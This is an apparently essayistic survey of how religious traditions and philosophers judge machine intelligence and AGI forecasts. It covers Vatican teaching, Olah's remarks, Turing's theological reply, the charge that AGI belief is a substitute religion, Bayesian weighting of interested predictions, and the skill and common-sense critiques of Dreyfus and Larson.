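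*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence, objects mainly to using the word "intelligence" as if it meant the same thing for humans and machines. According to the note, AI researchers use the word functionally, judging a system by its responses regardless of how it produces them, as in the Turing test. In humans, the note argues, intelligence belongs to the whole person. It follows Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, such as that a whole is greater than its part, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that a long proof mostly relies on.

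The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as much more than logic. It holds that body and soul form a single nature, so people think as living bodies and learn from experiences such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. People also learn from and with each other. The note's examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say. It holds that the ultimate purpose of intelligence is to seek what is true and good, and finally God. By this standard, it concludes, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

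This definition sets a demanding standard by requiring understanding. It does not conflict with a forecast of AGI defined by performance, which is close to how the Vatican itself describes AGI.

Some of the two departments' claims about the limits of AI are explicitly about the present. They compare human intelligence with "current" systems and write that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. The departments also say, without any time limit, that AI's mathematical framework imposes inherent limitations, that no device working solely with data can measure up to human experience, and that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. These claims are mainly about what a machine is or experiences, so a better product would not refute them. The departments accept that AI can simulate an empathetic response and that it already surpasses people in some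 specialised fields.

Moral discernment is a harder case because people also use it at work. A hospital ethicist has to notice what matters in a particular family's situation and give sound advice. If experienced ethicists judged an AI's advice as good as their own, the hospital would have the advice it needed, though the Vatican could still deny that the AI had discerned anything. If the AI's advice stayed poor, that would be a real obstacle to AGI, and people would discover it by comparing the AI's advice with the ethicists'.

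The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* warns against valuing people for the work they can do. It teaches that a person's dignity comes from being created in God's image and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. On this view, a machine that outperformed people at everything would not gain this dignity, and nobody would lose any because of it. A Catholic's view of human worth therefore need not depend on whether or when AGI arrives.

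### Magnifica humanitas and Olah's reply

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, which carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. Leo XIV had already raised AI in his first official address, two days after his election, according to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

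In paragraphs 97 to 99, Leo teaches that AI imitates functions of human intelligence but does not understand. He also warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly. The warning is sensible, since a claim that AI cannot do some particular task may be false within a year. It is less clear how far the warning should apply to the claim that AI does not understand. Someone who thinks understanding requires a spiritual soul will not expect a new model to change anything, but someone who denies that AI understands because of how today's systems work has to reconsider when the systems change.

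Leo presented the encyclical in person on 25 May. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, also spoke. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) describes him as an atheist. His speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), was much less definite than the encyclical about what these systems are. He said that developers grow their models and do not design every part the way an engineer designs an aeroplane. He reported evidence of introspection, along with internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added, "I don't know what that means", and asked the Church to help think about it.

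Olah did not claim that models feel anything. A state that functionally mirrors fear does some of what fear does, perhaps by making a system avoid something. A functionalist would count this as at least some evidence of a mental state. The Vatican's two departments would say that a functional description leaves out what matters most. The speech contains no experimental details. Anthropic benefits commercially when people find its models remarkable, although Olah opened by warning that every leading AI company has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing.

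Olah's description of the models also bears on Dorobantu's argument about relationships. He said they are "not the cold, calculating robots we were promised", because they are made from human words. If he is right, theologians cannot assume that machines will be obviously unlike people in conversation.

Palladium sees a deeper tension behind the friendly event, between a Church that values human beings as finite creatures and the many people in Silicon Valley who want to overcome human limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that AI will speed up medicine enough that most people alive today could live as long as they want. Leo counsels humility and warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means. They disagree about what people should want from the technology, and could do so even if they expected AGI in the same year.

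### Protestant, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist views

Protestants have no single authority on the subject. Lumbreras reports that Luther and Calvin thought humanity lost the image of God through sin, although Calvin conceded in his *Institutes* that a badly deformed remnant survives. If people can lose all or most of the image and still reason, as sinners do, then the image involves more than the power to reason, and a machine would not acquire it just by reasoning well.

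In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but denied that it would ever have the worth or dignity of those who bear God's image.

Christian scholars who know AI well have reached opposite conclusions about machines and the image of God. Dorobantu contrasts Noreen Herzfeld and Anne Foerst, who are both trained in theology and computer science. Herzfeld thinks people build AI out of a longing for someone to relate to and will be disappointed, because AI will never be capable of an authentic relationship. Foerst, who worked with the team that built the humanoid robot Cog at MIT, regards the image as a calling. She is willing to give up the claim that it makes humans different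 in kind from animals or machines, so a sufficiently intelligent robot might choose to take it up too. Karen O'Donnell has developed this idea. Jordan Wales objects that a person needs consciousness and an inner life, and that no machine built with current methods could have them. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters says that "nobody is at home" in such machines.

Jewish thinkers also disagree about what the image of God is. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher, identified it with the intellect in the opening chapter of his *Guide of the Perplexed*. In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965), Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik connected the image in Genesis 1 with human creativity and the drive to master nature. On his account, building a thinking machine could be a way of acting in God's image.

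Jewish writers have also long discussed artificial people. In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), a sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. The man does not answer, so Rabbi Zeira tells him to return to dust. The commentator Samuel Edels explained around 1600 that Rava could not create the power of the soul, which is speech. A century later Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, a golem, could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided it could not, arguing that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's creation if it had been of use.

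A machine that talks poses a much greater problem for Edels's explanation than for Ashkenazi's ruling, which did not depend on whether the golem could speak. Someone who accepted Edels's explanation would have to grant the machine a soul or distinguish real speech from producing suitable sentences. Neither rabbi, however, was predicting what engineers would build. Some rabbis now worry about the machines themselves. In a column on religious scholars who met Anthropic, Scalia (*AI*) mentions a rabbi's remark that if AI is conscious, it will be enslaved.

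Muslims share part of the doctrine. A well-known saying of Muhammad is that God created Adam in his image, but commentators have long argued over whether "his" refers to God or to Adam, partly because the Quran says that nothing is like God (42:11). The Quran more often describes human beings as God's deputies on earth (2:30), which is closer to the functional reading. It also says that God breathed his spirit into Adam (15:29), and that people know only a little about the spirit (17:85). A Muslim could take the last verse as a reason not to judge whether a machine might have a spirit.

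In *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali held that God directly causes every event, so fire has no power of its own to burn cotton. In the same chapter, he wrote that God cannot create knowledge in an inanimate thing, but only because "inanimate" means not apprehending. A stone that God caused to know something would no longer be inanimate. On this view, God could create knowledge in silicon, but an engineer could not produce it in anything without him. Other Muslim thinkers, especially those who followed Aristotle, gave natural causes a larger role.

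Buddhists can doubt that machines could be conscious even though they do not believe in a creator who made people in his image and generally deny that anyone has a permanent self. The seventh-century Indian philosopher Dharmakirti argued that a moment of consciousness has to arise from an earlier one, because matter alone cannot be its main cause. If he was right, engineers cannot make a mind out of circuits, but an existing mind might take a new body, as Buddhists believe happens in rebirth. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right.

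The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori went further, writing in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Many East Asian Buddhists attribute this potential to everything, including plants and stones, so Mori was not claiming that robots have a special power of thought. The scholar Robert Geraci, whom Dorobantu cites, suggests that East Asian religious traditions distinguish less sharply between natural and artificial things, and that this helps to explain Japan's enthusiasm for robots. Such enthusiasm is little evidence of how capable robots will become.

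### Whether God could give a machine a soul

Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper in which he proposed his test. The first was the religious argument that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

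Turing said he accepted no part of this but would try to answer in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power. God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, though one might expect him to do so only when a mutation had given the elephant a brain good enough to serve that soul. The same could be true of a machine. Building one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. In both cases, he wrote, people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

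Turing put little weight on this reply, which he called speculation. He said that theological arguments did not impress him and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus. He also repeated the false belief that Muslims deny women souls. Still, his logical point is sound. To get from "God gives souls to human beings" to "no machine can ever think", one has to add that God could not or would not give a soul to a machine. Scalia writes that the spirit "cannot be infused into machinery". If she means that engineers cannot do it, Turing already grants that. If she means that God cannot, she needs an argument such as the Thomist one that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have a soul.

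Some believers take seriously the possibility that an artificial mind could have a soul. In *AI Does Not Pose A Challenge To Christianity*, Briggs quotes an article from The Atlantic whose writer presumes that many Christians would say that a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, or a human clone, has a soul even though people had a hand in making them. The article also quotes McHargue, who asks whether a digital copy of a human brain would have one too. Briggs accepts that the child has a soul but denies that the copy would. He says that a person is a living body with intellect and will, so copying the brain would not copy the person.

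Briggs nevertheless allows elsewhere that a living, organic computer might one day function as a mind. So he thinks that people could help make something with a mind, but that it would have to be alive. The mathematician John Puddefoot thought that, to have humanlike intelligence, a robot would have to grow, feel pain and know that it was going to die. Lumbreras asks whether a machine with an inner life might bear God's image indirectly, because people made it in theirs. She builds on Philip Hefner's description of human beings as "created co-creators".

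None of these writers is describing today's chatbots, which are neither alive nor copies of anyone's brain. Turing's reply doesn't help predict when a machine with a soul will arrive, because it makes that depend partly on what God decides. A machine that only had to perform a person's tasks would not depend on that decision unless the tasks required a soul.

### From doctrine to a forecast

Some religious writers conclude that AGI is not coming, though not always because of their religion. Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, rejects AGI in religious language but describes his case as principally philosophical and scientific. Others reject machine intelligence, but by "intelligence" they mean something that has little to do with performance. First Things' *Artificial Intelligence is Lost in the Woods* (2007) expresses profound doubt that any machine would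 ever be "actually intelligent", by which the writer means conscious.

In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, Briggs argues that a computer is a collection of switches, which differs from an abacus only in degree. He says nobody would call it alive if it ticked once a day, and that speed cannot make it alive. He concludes that computers will never have an intellect, and that they are inherently limited "and so will not take over the world". Even if he is right about the intellect, it does not follow that computers will not take over the world, since a missile has no intellect and can still destroy a city. How much a mindless machine could do is a separate question, and Briggs expects such machines to be beneficial in many ways.

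Eric Sammons makes a more direct forecast in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* (2026), published in the Catholic magazine Crisis. He says that AGI will not happen "any time soon, if ever". He first defines AGI by performance, as a system that could do any cognitive task an educated human can do, but then requires it to match the smartest human in every field. His examples are doing taxes, helping a child with mathematics, diagnosing an illness and writing a sonnet, all as well as the best professionals. A system could meet the first standard long before the second, so part of his disagreement with the forecasters may only be about the definition.

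Sammons compares AI to the world's greatest dribbler of a basketball, who cannot shoot, pass, defend or even run with the ball, and whom no professional team would want. He says AI is similarly amazing in "a thin slice of what we call intelligence". This claim about missing skills needs no religious premise. He also credits AI with disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that experts had failed to settle for almost a century, and with helping him repair his car from a few photographs. These abilities are so different that the comparison to a player with one skill fits poorly. Even if AI's abilities are narrow today, predicting the next few years requires knowing how fast they are broadening.

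He says the forecasters are mistaken because they don't understand what intelligence is, and adds that many of them are socially awkward. People who have spent their lives with computers may well overlook abilities they rarely use, but this only explains why they might be wrong and doesn't show that they are. It also shifts the argument from what AI can do to what intelligence is, even though he defines AGI only in terms of tasks.

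A Catholic reader might strengthen the argument with *Antiqua et nova*, where the Vatican's two departments say that AI's abilities are only a fraction of those of the human mind. The argument would then go as follows:

1. Human intelligence includes bodily experience, moral discernment and relationships with other people and with God.
2. No machine can have these.
3. Some cognitive tasks cannot be done well without them.
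4. Therefore no machine will be able to do every cognitive task that people can.

The first premise is Catholic teaching. The second goes beyond the Vatican's position on moral discernment and relationships. The Vatican says AI cannot "currently" replicate these, though it is firmer about bodily experience and empathy. The third premise is a claim about medicine, teaching, poetry and other work, not a doctrine, and the argument fails without it.

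The third premise is plausible for some jobs. A good doctor notices when a frightened patient is not ready to hear a diagnosis, and she may be drawing on her own experience of fear. A machine without that experience might handle the conversation badly, or it might learn to handle it well from many thousands of such conversations, as a doctor who has never had cancer learns to talk to patients who have it. Neither Genesis nor the encyclical settles which will happen.

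If the argument works, it also supports the claim that artificial general intelligence will never arrive, whereas Sammons's headline claim about timing requires only that machines will lack some necessary skill for a good while yet. He could defend that claim without theology by naming the skill and giving evidence that progress on it is slow. If a machine came to do all four of his example jobs as well as the best accountant, tutor, doctor and poet, Sammons would have to revise his forecast, even though Catholics would have no reason to change what they believe about human dignity.

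## The charge that belief in AGI is a substitute religion

Sammons's remark that many AI forecasters are socially awkward is about the people who predict AGI, not the machines. Other critics make a much fuller objection of this type, arguing that people expect AGI because it promises what religion used to promise, or because the promise itself brings in money and power.

### AGI as an idol

Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, calls AGI an idol, meaning a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one. In his view, a hoped-for technology becomes an idol only when enthusiasm for it turns into a zeal to put it in God's place. He draws on Isaiah 44, where a craftsman cuts down a tree, burns part of it to cook his dinner, carves the rest into a god and fails to see that he is worshipping his own handiwork.

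As evidence, Dembski cites reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the company, and that Sam Altman described AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky". These reports show that people at OpenAI were excited, but they might have been excited whether or not they were close to success. Dembski also mocks the inventor Ray Kurzweil for following *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and compares him to a man whose sandwich board announces that the world ends today. But Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and that date has not yet come. The comparison therefore fails, because he has not given people the reason to stop listening that a prophet gives by repeatedly postponing the end.

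Dembski separates the idolatry charge from the question of whether AGI is possible. He writes that the idol's power lies in people's faith that AGI is attainable, whether or not it is. He also recognises that his labels will sound like insults to anyone who finds AGI credible, so he offers separate arguments against it, including that children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. His conclusion that AGI will never arrive must rest on these arguments. He asks whether AGI would still be an idol if somebody built it, but sets the question aside as a mere counterfactual. The biblical story of the golden calf suggests that a working AGI could still be an idol, since the calf was a real object and the sin was to worship it.

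The Vatican makes a similar charge near the end of *Antiqua et nova*, but directs it mainly at people who have drifted away from God and turn to AI for meaning. The note warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to, while the idols in Psalm 115 have mouths but cannot speak. It adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which made it. People could make this mistake with existing chatbots, so the warning has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

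### The apocalyptic pattern

Secular scholars have compared belief in AGI to religion without defending God against a rival. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He is describing a secular eschatology, meaning beliefs about the end of history and the final fate of humanity.

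In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) sets out the parallels in detail. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is cyberspace, and people enter it by "uploading", or copying the pattern of their brains into a machine. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them. They think evolution and the exponential growth of computing power make the outcome inevitable, whereas the ancient writers thought God had settled it in advance.

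Most of this evidence comes from texts, though Geraci also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for a book. He contrasts Western hopes with those in Japan, where he also traces enthusiasm for robots partly to religion. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories first installed robots, but people welcomed the machines into ordinary life instead of hoping they would offer an escape from the body. The contrast supports his claim that religion affects people's hopes for robots. He also makes the stronger claim that the Western belief in uploading results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. The resemblance between the two beliefs is weaker evidence for this claim, because people who fear death could arrive at similar hopes independently.

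The comparison also covers much more than AGI. A forecast that some system will pass a battery of cognitive tests by 2035 involves no alienation, paradise or new body, and someone could expect AGI soon while thinking that uploading is nonsense. Not all the writers Geraci groups together expect a new body either. Kevin Warwick expects people to keep theirs and add computers to their brains.

Geraci thinks the predictions deserve study because they influence public debate and funding, whether or not they are accurate, and he does not claim to have refuted them. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) says that he neither supports nor rejects promises of immortality, old or new. He did think AGI was still far off, but his reason was that ChatGPT only predicts text and knows nothing. That objection is to the technology and does not depend on the comparison with religion. Thelot (2026), in *The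 AI Apocalypse*, has since applied Geraci's comparison to what she calls the "more contemporary emissaries" of Moravec and Kurzweil.

### Ideologies and investors

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in 2024 how AGI had become such a dominant goal. They trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces their argument on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

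Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres use three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and funding, and historical research on eugenics and transhumanism. They point out that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and that both movements are preoccupied with IQ. They also find a shared eschatology in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. They report that billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them, and that this money has motivated much of the research on AGI.

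The acronym covers people who disagree sharply. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections, but complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. Gebru and Torres do acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to these ideologies.

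Brennan's most useful point for forecasting is that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI may drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't, whatever either believes about future generations. The history of transhumanism cannot settle which of them is right. Religious devotion funded Europe's cathedrals, most of which were finished, and funding from believers in AGI might likewise be a reason to expect it sooner, if it is attainable at all.

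In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the octopus paper, argue that "AGI" is a vague term that helps executives attract investment while avoiding accountability. They quote Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said at a White House event announcing Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, that AGI was coming "very, very soon." They also cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They add that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related complaint that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

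These examples show that some people gain when others believe AGI is close. But a company can also have a financial reason to prefer a later date. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived, so it had good reason to want a definition that would be hard to meet.

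### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Johannes Kepler was drawn to Copernicus's astronomy partly because he saw the sun as an image of God the Father and so thought it belonged at the centre. Modern astronomers don't share that reason, but they agree that the planets orbit the sun. Likewise, Kurzweil may hope that AGI will save him from death and still be right about when it will arrive.

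The origin of a claim matters more when people have to take it on trust. If someone argues that computing power has grown at a certain rate and will continue to do so, others can check the figures and challenge the assumption, so what she hopes to gain doesn't matter. But if a chief executive says he has seen unreleased models that convince him AGI is two years away, outsiders cannot examine the models. They have to rely on his honesty and judgment, and the value of his shares is a good reason to trust both less.

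Many forecasts mix argument and testimony. A company might publish impressive test results that anyone can reproduce but leave out the tests on which its model did badly. The company's motive is then a reason to look for the missing results, and perhaps to wait for an independent evaluation, but not to ignore the results that outsiders have confirmed.

### Motives on both sides

Defenders of near-term forecasts reply that people with little to gain make them too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Some academics and members of forecasting panels also expect AGI soon. Their estimates are weaker as independent evidence, however, if they are based on what the companies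 say.

Some developers who predict AGI also ask for a slower pace, which could cost them revenue. But Gebru and Torres argue, as Jaiswal reports, that warnings about existential risk let companies present themselves as safety organisations while they continue to build unsafe products. A warning costs a company little money and may even advertise how powerful its product is, so an expensive delay is better evidence that the company believes what it says.

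Showing that AGI developers are sincere does not answer the religious charge, though. Critics who point to financial motives suggest that executives would predict AGI whether or not they believed in it, while Dembski and Geraci describe people who believe in it wholeheartedly. A developer who gives up profits because he expects AGI is probably not lying, but neither is a preacher who sells his house because he expects the Last Judgment. Such sacrifices are evidence that people hold a belief, but we still have to ask what evidence they have for it.

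Sceptics have motives as well. In his 1950 paper, Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought people like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals are especially prone to this because they value thinking so highly. He suggested that such people needed consolation more than refutation. Geraci similarly says that reactions to the idea of a robot equal to a human reveal more about people than about robots.

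Dembski reports that AGI's supporters accuse sceptics of lacking the humility to admit that machines might surpass them. He replies that true humility means seeing one's proper place in the order of being, and that people humiliate themselves by ranking themselves below machines. This assumes that machines belong below people. He also has a stake in the answer, since he has spent much of his career arguing that unguided natural processes could not have produced the complexity of living things. Hanna and Bender have a smaller financial interest, because their article ends by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*. They would also be embarrassed if AGI arrived next year. None of this refutes Dembski's argument about how children learn language or Hanna and Bender's complaint that the term "AGI" is vague.

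### How far a motive should move a forecast

How much weight to give an interested person's prediction depends on how much likelier he would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem expresses this with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × P(he predicts it, if true) / P(he predicts it, if false)

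Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then hears an expert predict it. The expert would make this prediction 80% of the time if AGI were coming by then, and 20% of the time if it weren't. His prediction multiplies her odds by four and raises her forecast to 63%. A chief executive raising money might make the same prediction 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. The executive's prediction would raise her forecast from 30% to only 32%.

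If she had mistaken the chief executive for an impartial expert and raised her estimate to 63%, learning about his shares should bring it back down to 32%. That gives her no reason to go below 30%, because a prediction he would have made anyway isn't evidence against AGI. If she based her 30% partly on what other company heads had said, she should discount their statements too, and could end up well below 30%. She should keep her original estimate if she based it on test results she had checked.

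By the same figures, the chief executive is worth listening to when he speaks against his interest. If he said that AGI would not arrive by 2035, her forecast should fall from 30% to about 13%, nearly as far as the 10% that the impartial expert's denial would justify. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who has built a career on denying that AGI is near. Another denial from him should barely change anyone's forecast, but if he announced that he now expected AGI within five years, it would be worth finding out what had changed his mind.

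## Arguments from skill and common sense, and how their predictions fared

Another way to judge forecasters is to check their past predictions. Since the 1960s, philosophers who think machines lack skill or common sense have been naming tasks that they expected computers to fail at. The researchers they criticised also made predictions, often with dates.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He had written the lecture with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They had some reason for excitement, because a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw had just proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion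 and discover and prove an important new theorem.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, later hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, put them in touch. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later difficulty across the field. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. Programmers soon had a mechanical dictionary, but no program could reliably use context to choose the right word. In 1957 one researcher had promised a device that would read a whole printed page in about two years, but by 1965 it had still not appeared.

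Dreyfus thought these projects had stalled because programs searched through explicit possibilities, while people mostly do something else. In an example from Simon's own evidence, a chess player thinking aloud notices that a rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", which he agreed computers could do. He doubted that the player had found the rook by checking possibilities unconsciously, because a player who could count that quickly and accurately would seem to have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting to finish the job. Dreyfus suggested that cues from the whole board guide a player's attention without the player ever listing them.

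### Skill, bodies and the frame problem

Dreyfus developed the argument in a 1972 book, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine and often cannot state any rule. Dreyfus thought the experienced driver was no longer following the rule, even unconsciously. He thought skill belongs to a body with needs and habits, which make some things in a situation stand out. For example, a chair looks like something to sit on to a creature whose legs bend and get tired.

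A machine without such a body would have to work out what matters from a list of facts, and he argued that nobody could write the list. In the 1965 report he used the example of betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past performance usually matter, but the horse might also be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A computer could never finish checking every such fact, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Adding a rule for picking out the relevant facts would not help, because the computer would need another rule to determine when that one applied.

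AI researchers ran into a version of this difficulty themselves. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem, which is how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. A programmer might have to state, for example, that painting a box does not move it. With 100 actions and 100 properties, nearly 10,000 such statements might be needed. Logicians later found more compact methods, but by then philosophers had begun to use the name for the wider problem of working out which facts are relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated that problem in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still deducing the consequences of pulling out the battery's wagon, just after it has proved the irrelevant fact that this will not change the colour of the walls.

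Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, pointed out in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that people don't consider infinitely many facts either. Most gamblers would also miss the goldenrod. A machine that only has to do as well as a person can leave things out too. This refutes the claim that a finite machine must fall short of human intelligence, but it doesn't explain how people pick out roughly the right facts so quickly, which the programs of the time could not do.

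Papert also objected to using introspection as evidence. He argued that a player's experience of chess shows little about how the brain plays it and nothing about how a machine would have to play it.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Two years later Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

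The sentence is in the present tense, which supports Dreyfus. Later accounts overstated his claim. According to *MacHack Attack*, he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. In an interview quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt recalled him saying something like "computers will never be any good for chess". The ten-year-old in Dreyfus's report was a real child, a novice who beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

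He did make a prediction about chess elsewhere in the report. He argued that a program cannot follow every line of play, so it has to discard some, and it may discard the winning one. He concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". In his 1972 book he wrote that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving, as he would have expected. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today no human can compete with the best programs.

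Papert had identified the mistake in 1968. A chess player has about 30 legal moves on average and a checkers player about 7, so looking n moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining about 30ⁿ positions in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six moves, that is 729 million positions in chess and some 118,000 in checkers. Dreyfus treated this as a difference in kind that made checkers suitable for computers and chess unsuitable. Papert replied that how far ahead a program could look depended on the size of the computer, and that Dreyfus's theory allowed "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed less than four seconds to examine 729 million.

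### Larson on abduction

The computer scientist Erik Larson made a newer argument from common sense in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He relied on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's concept of abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation from a surprising fact.

Larson argued that AGI awaits a discovery that nobody can schedule, because nobody knows how to program abduction, which is guessing at an explanation for what one observes. A woman who comes home to a wet kitchen floor and guesses that a pipe has burst is using abduction. She cannot validly deduce a burst pipe from the wet floor, because the dog might have knocked over its bowl. Nor is she just generalising from past cases, which is induction, since this may be the first time it has happened to her. Larson argued that the older AI programs performed deduction, that machine learning performs induction,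 and that no combination of the two yields abduction. He did not claim that AGI was impossible.

Bayes' theorem lets us compare explanations once someone has listed them. In the case of a wet floor, a burst pipe would almost certainly cause it but is rare, while a spilled bowl is common. Larson argues that someone must first think of the pipe and the bowl and ignore countless sillier possibilities, which is Dreyfus's problem of relevance again.

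The argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how it learned. Learning to predict text is induction, but this does not limit a language model to induction when it makes a prediction. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a model would have to do something like work out who did it. Experiments are needed to determine whether present models do this or rely on familiar plots.

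Larson used Winograd schemas as an example of what he thought systems could not learn from data. These are pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small". Changing one word changes what "it" refers to, from the trophy to the suitcase. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, not much better than guessing. But by 2019, before Larson's book came out, a language model had reached 90% on the best-known set of 273. The researchers who reported this suspected that the model was relying on accidental patterns in the wording, so they built a larger and harder set. The best system scored 79% on it and people scored 94%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the harder set in 2023. The schemas are therefore no longer an example of something that systems trained on data cannot do, though a high score does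 not prove that a system reasons as people do.

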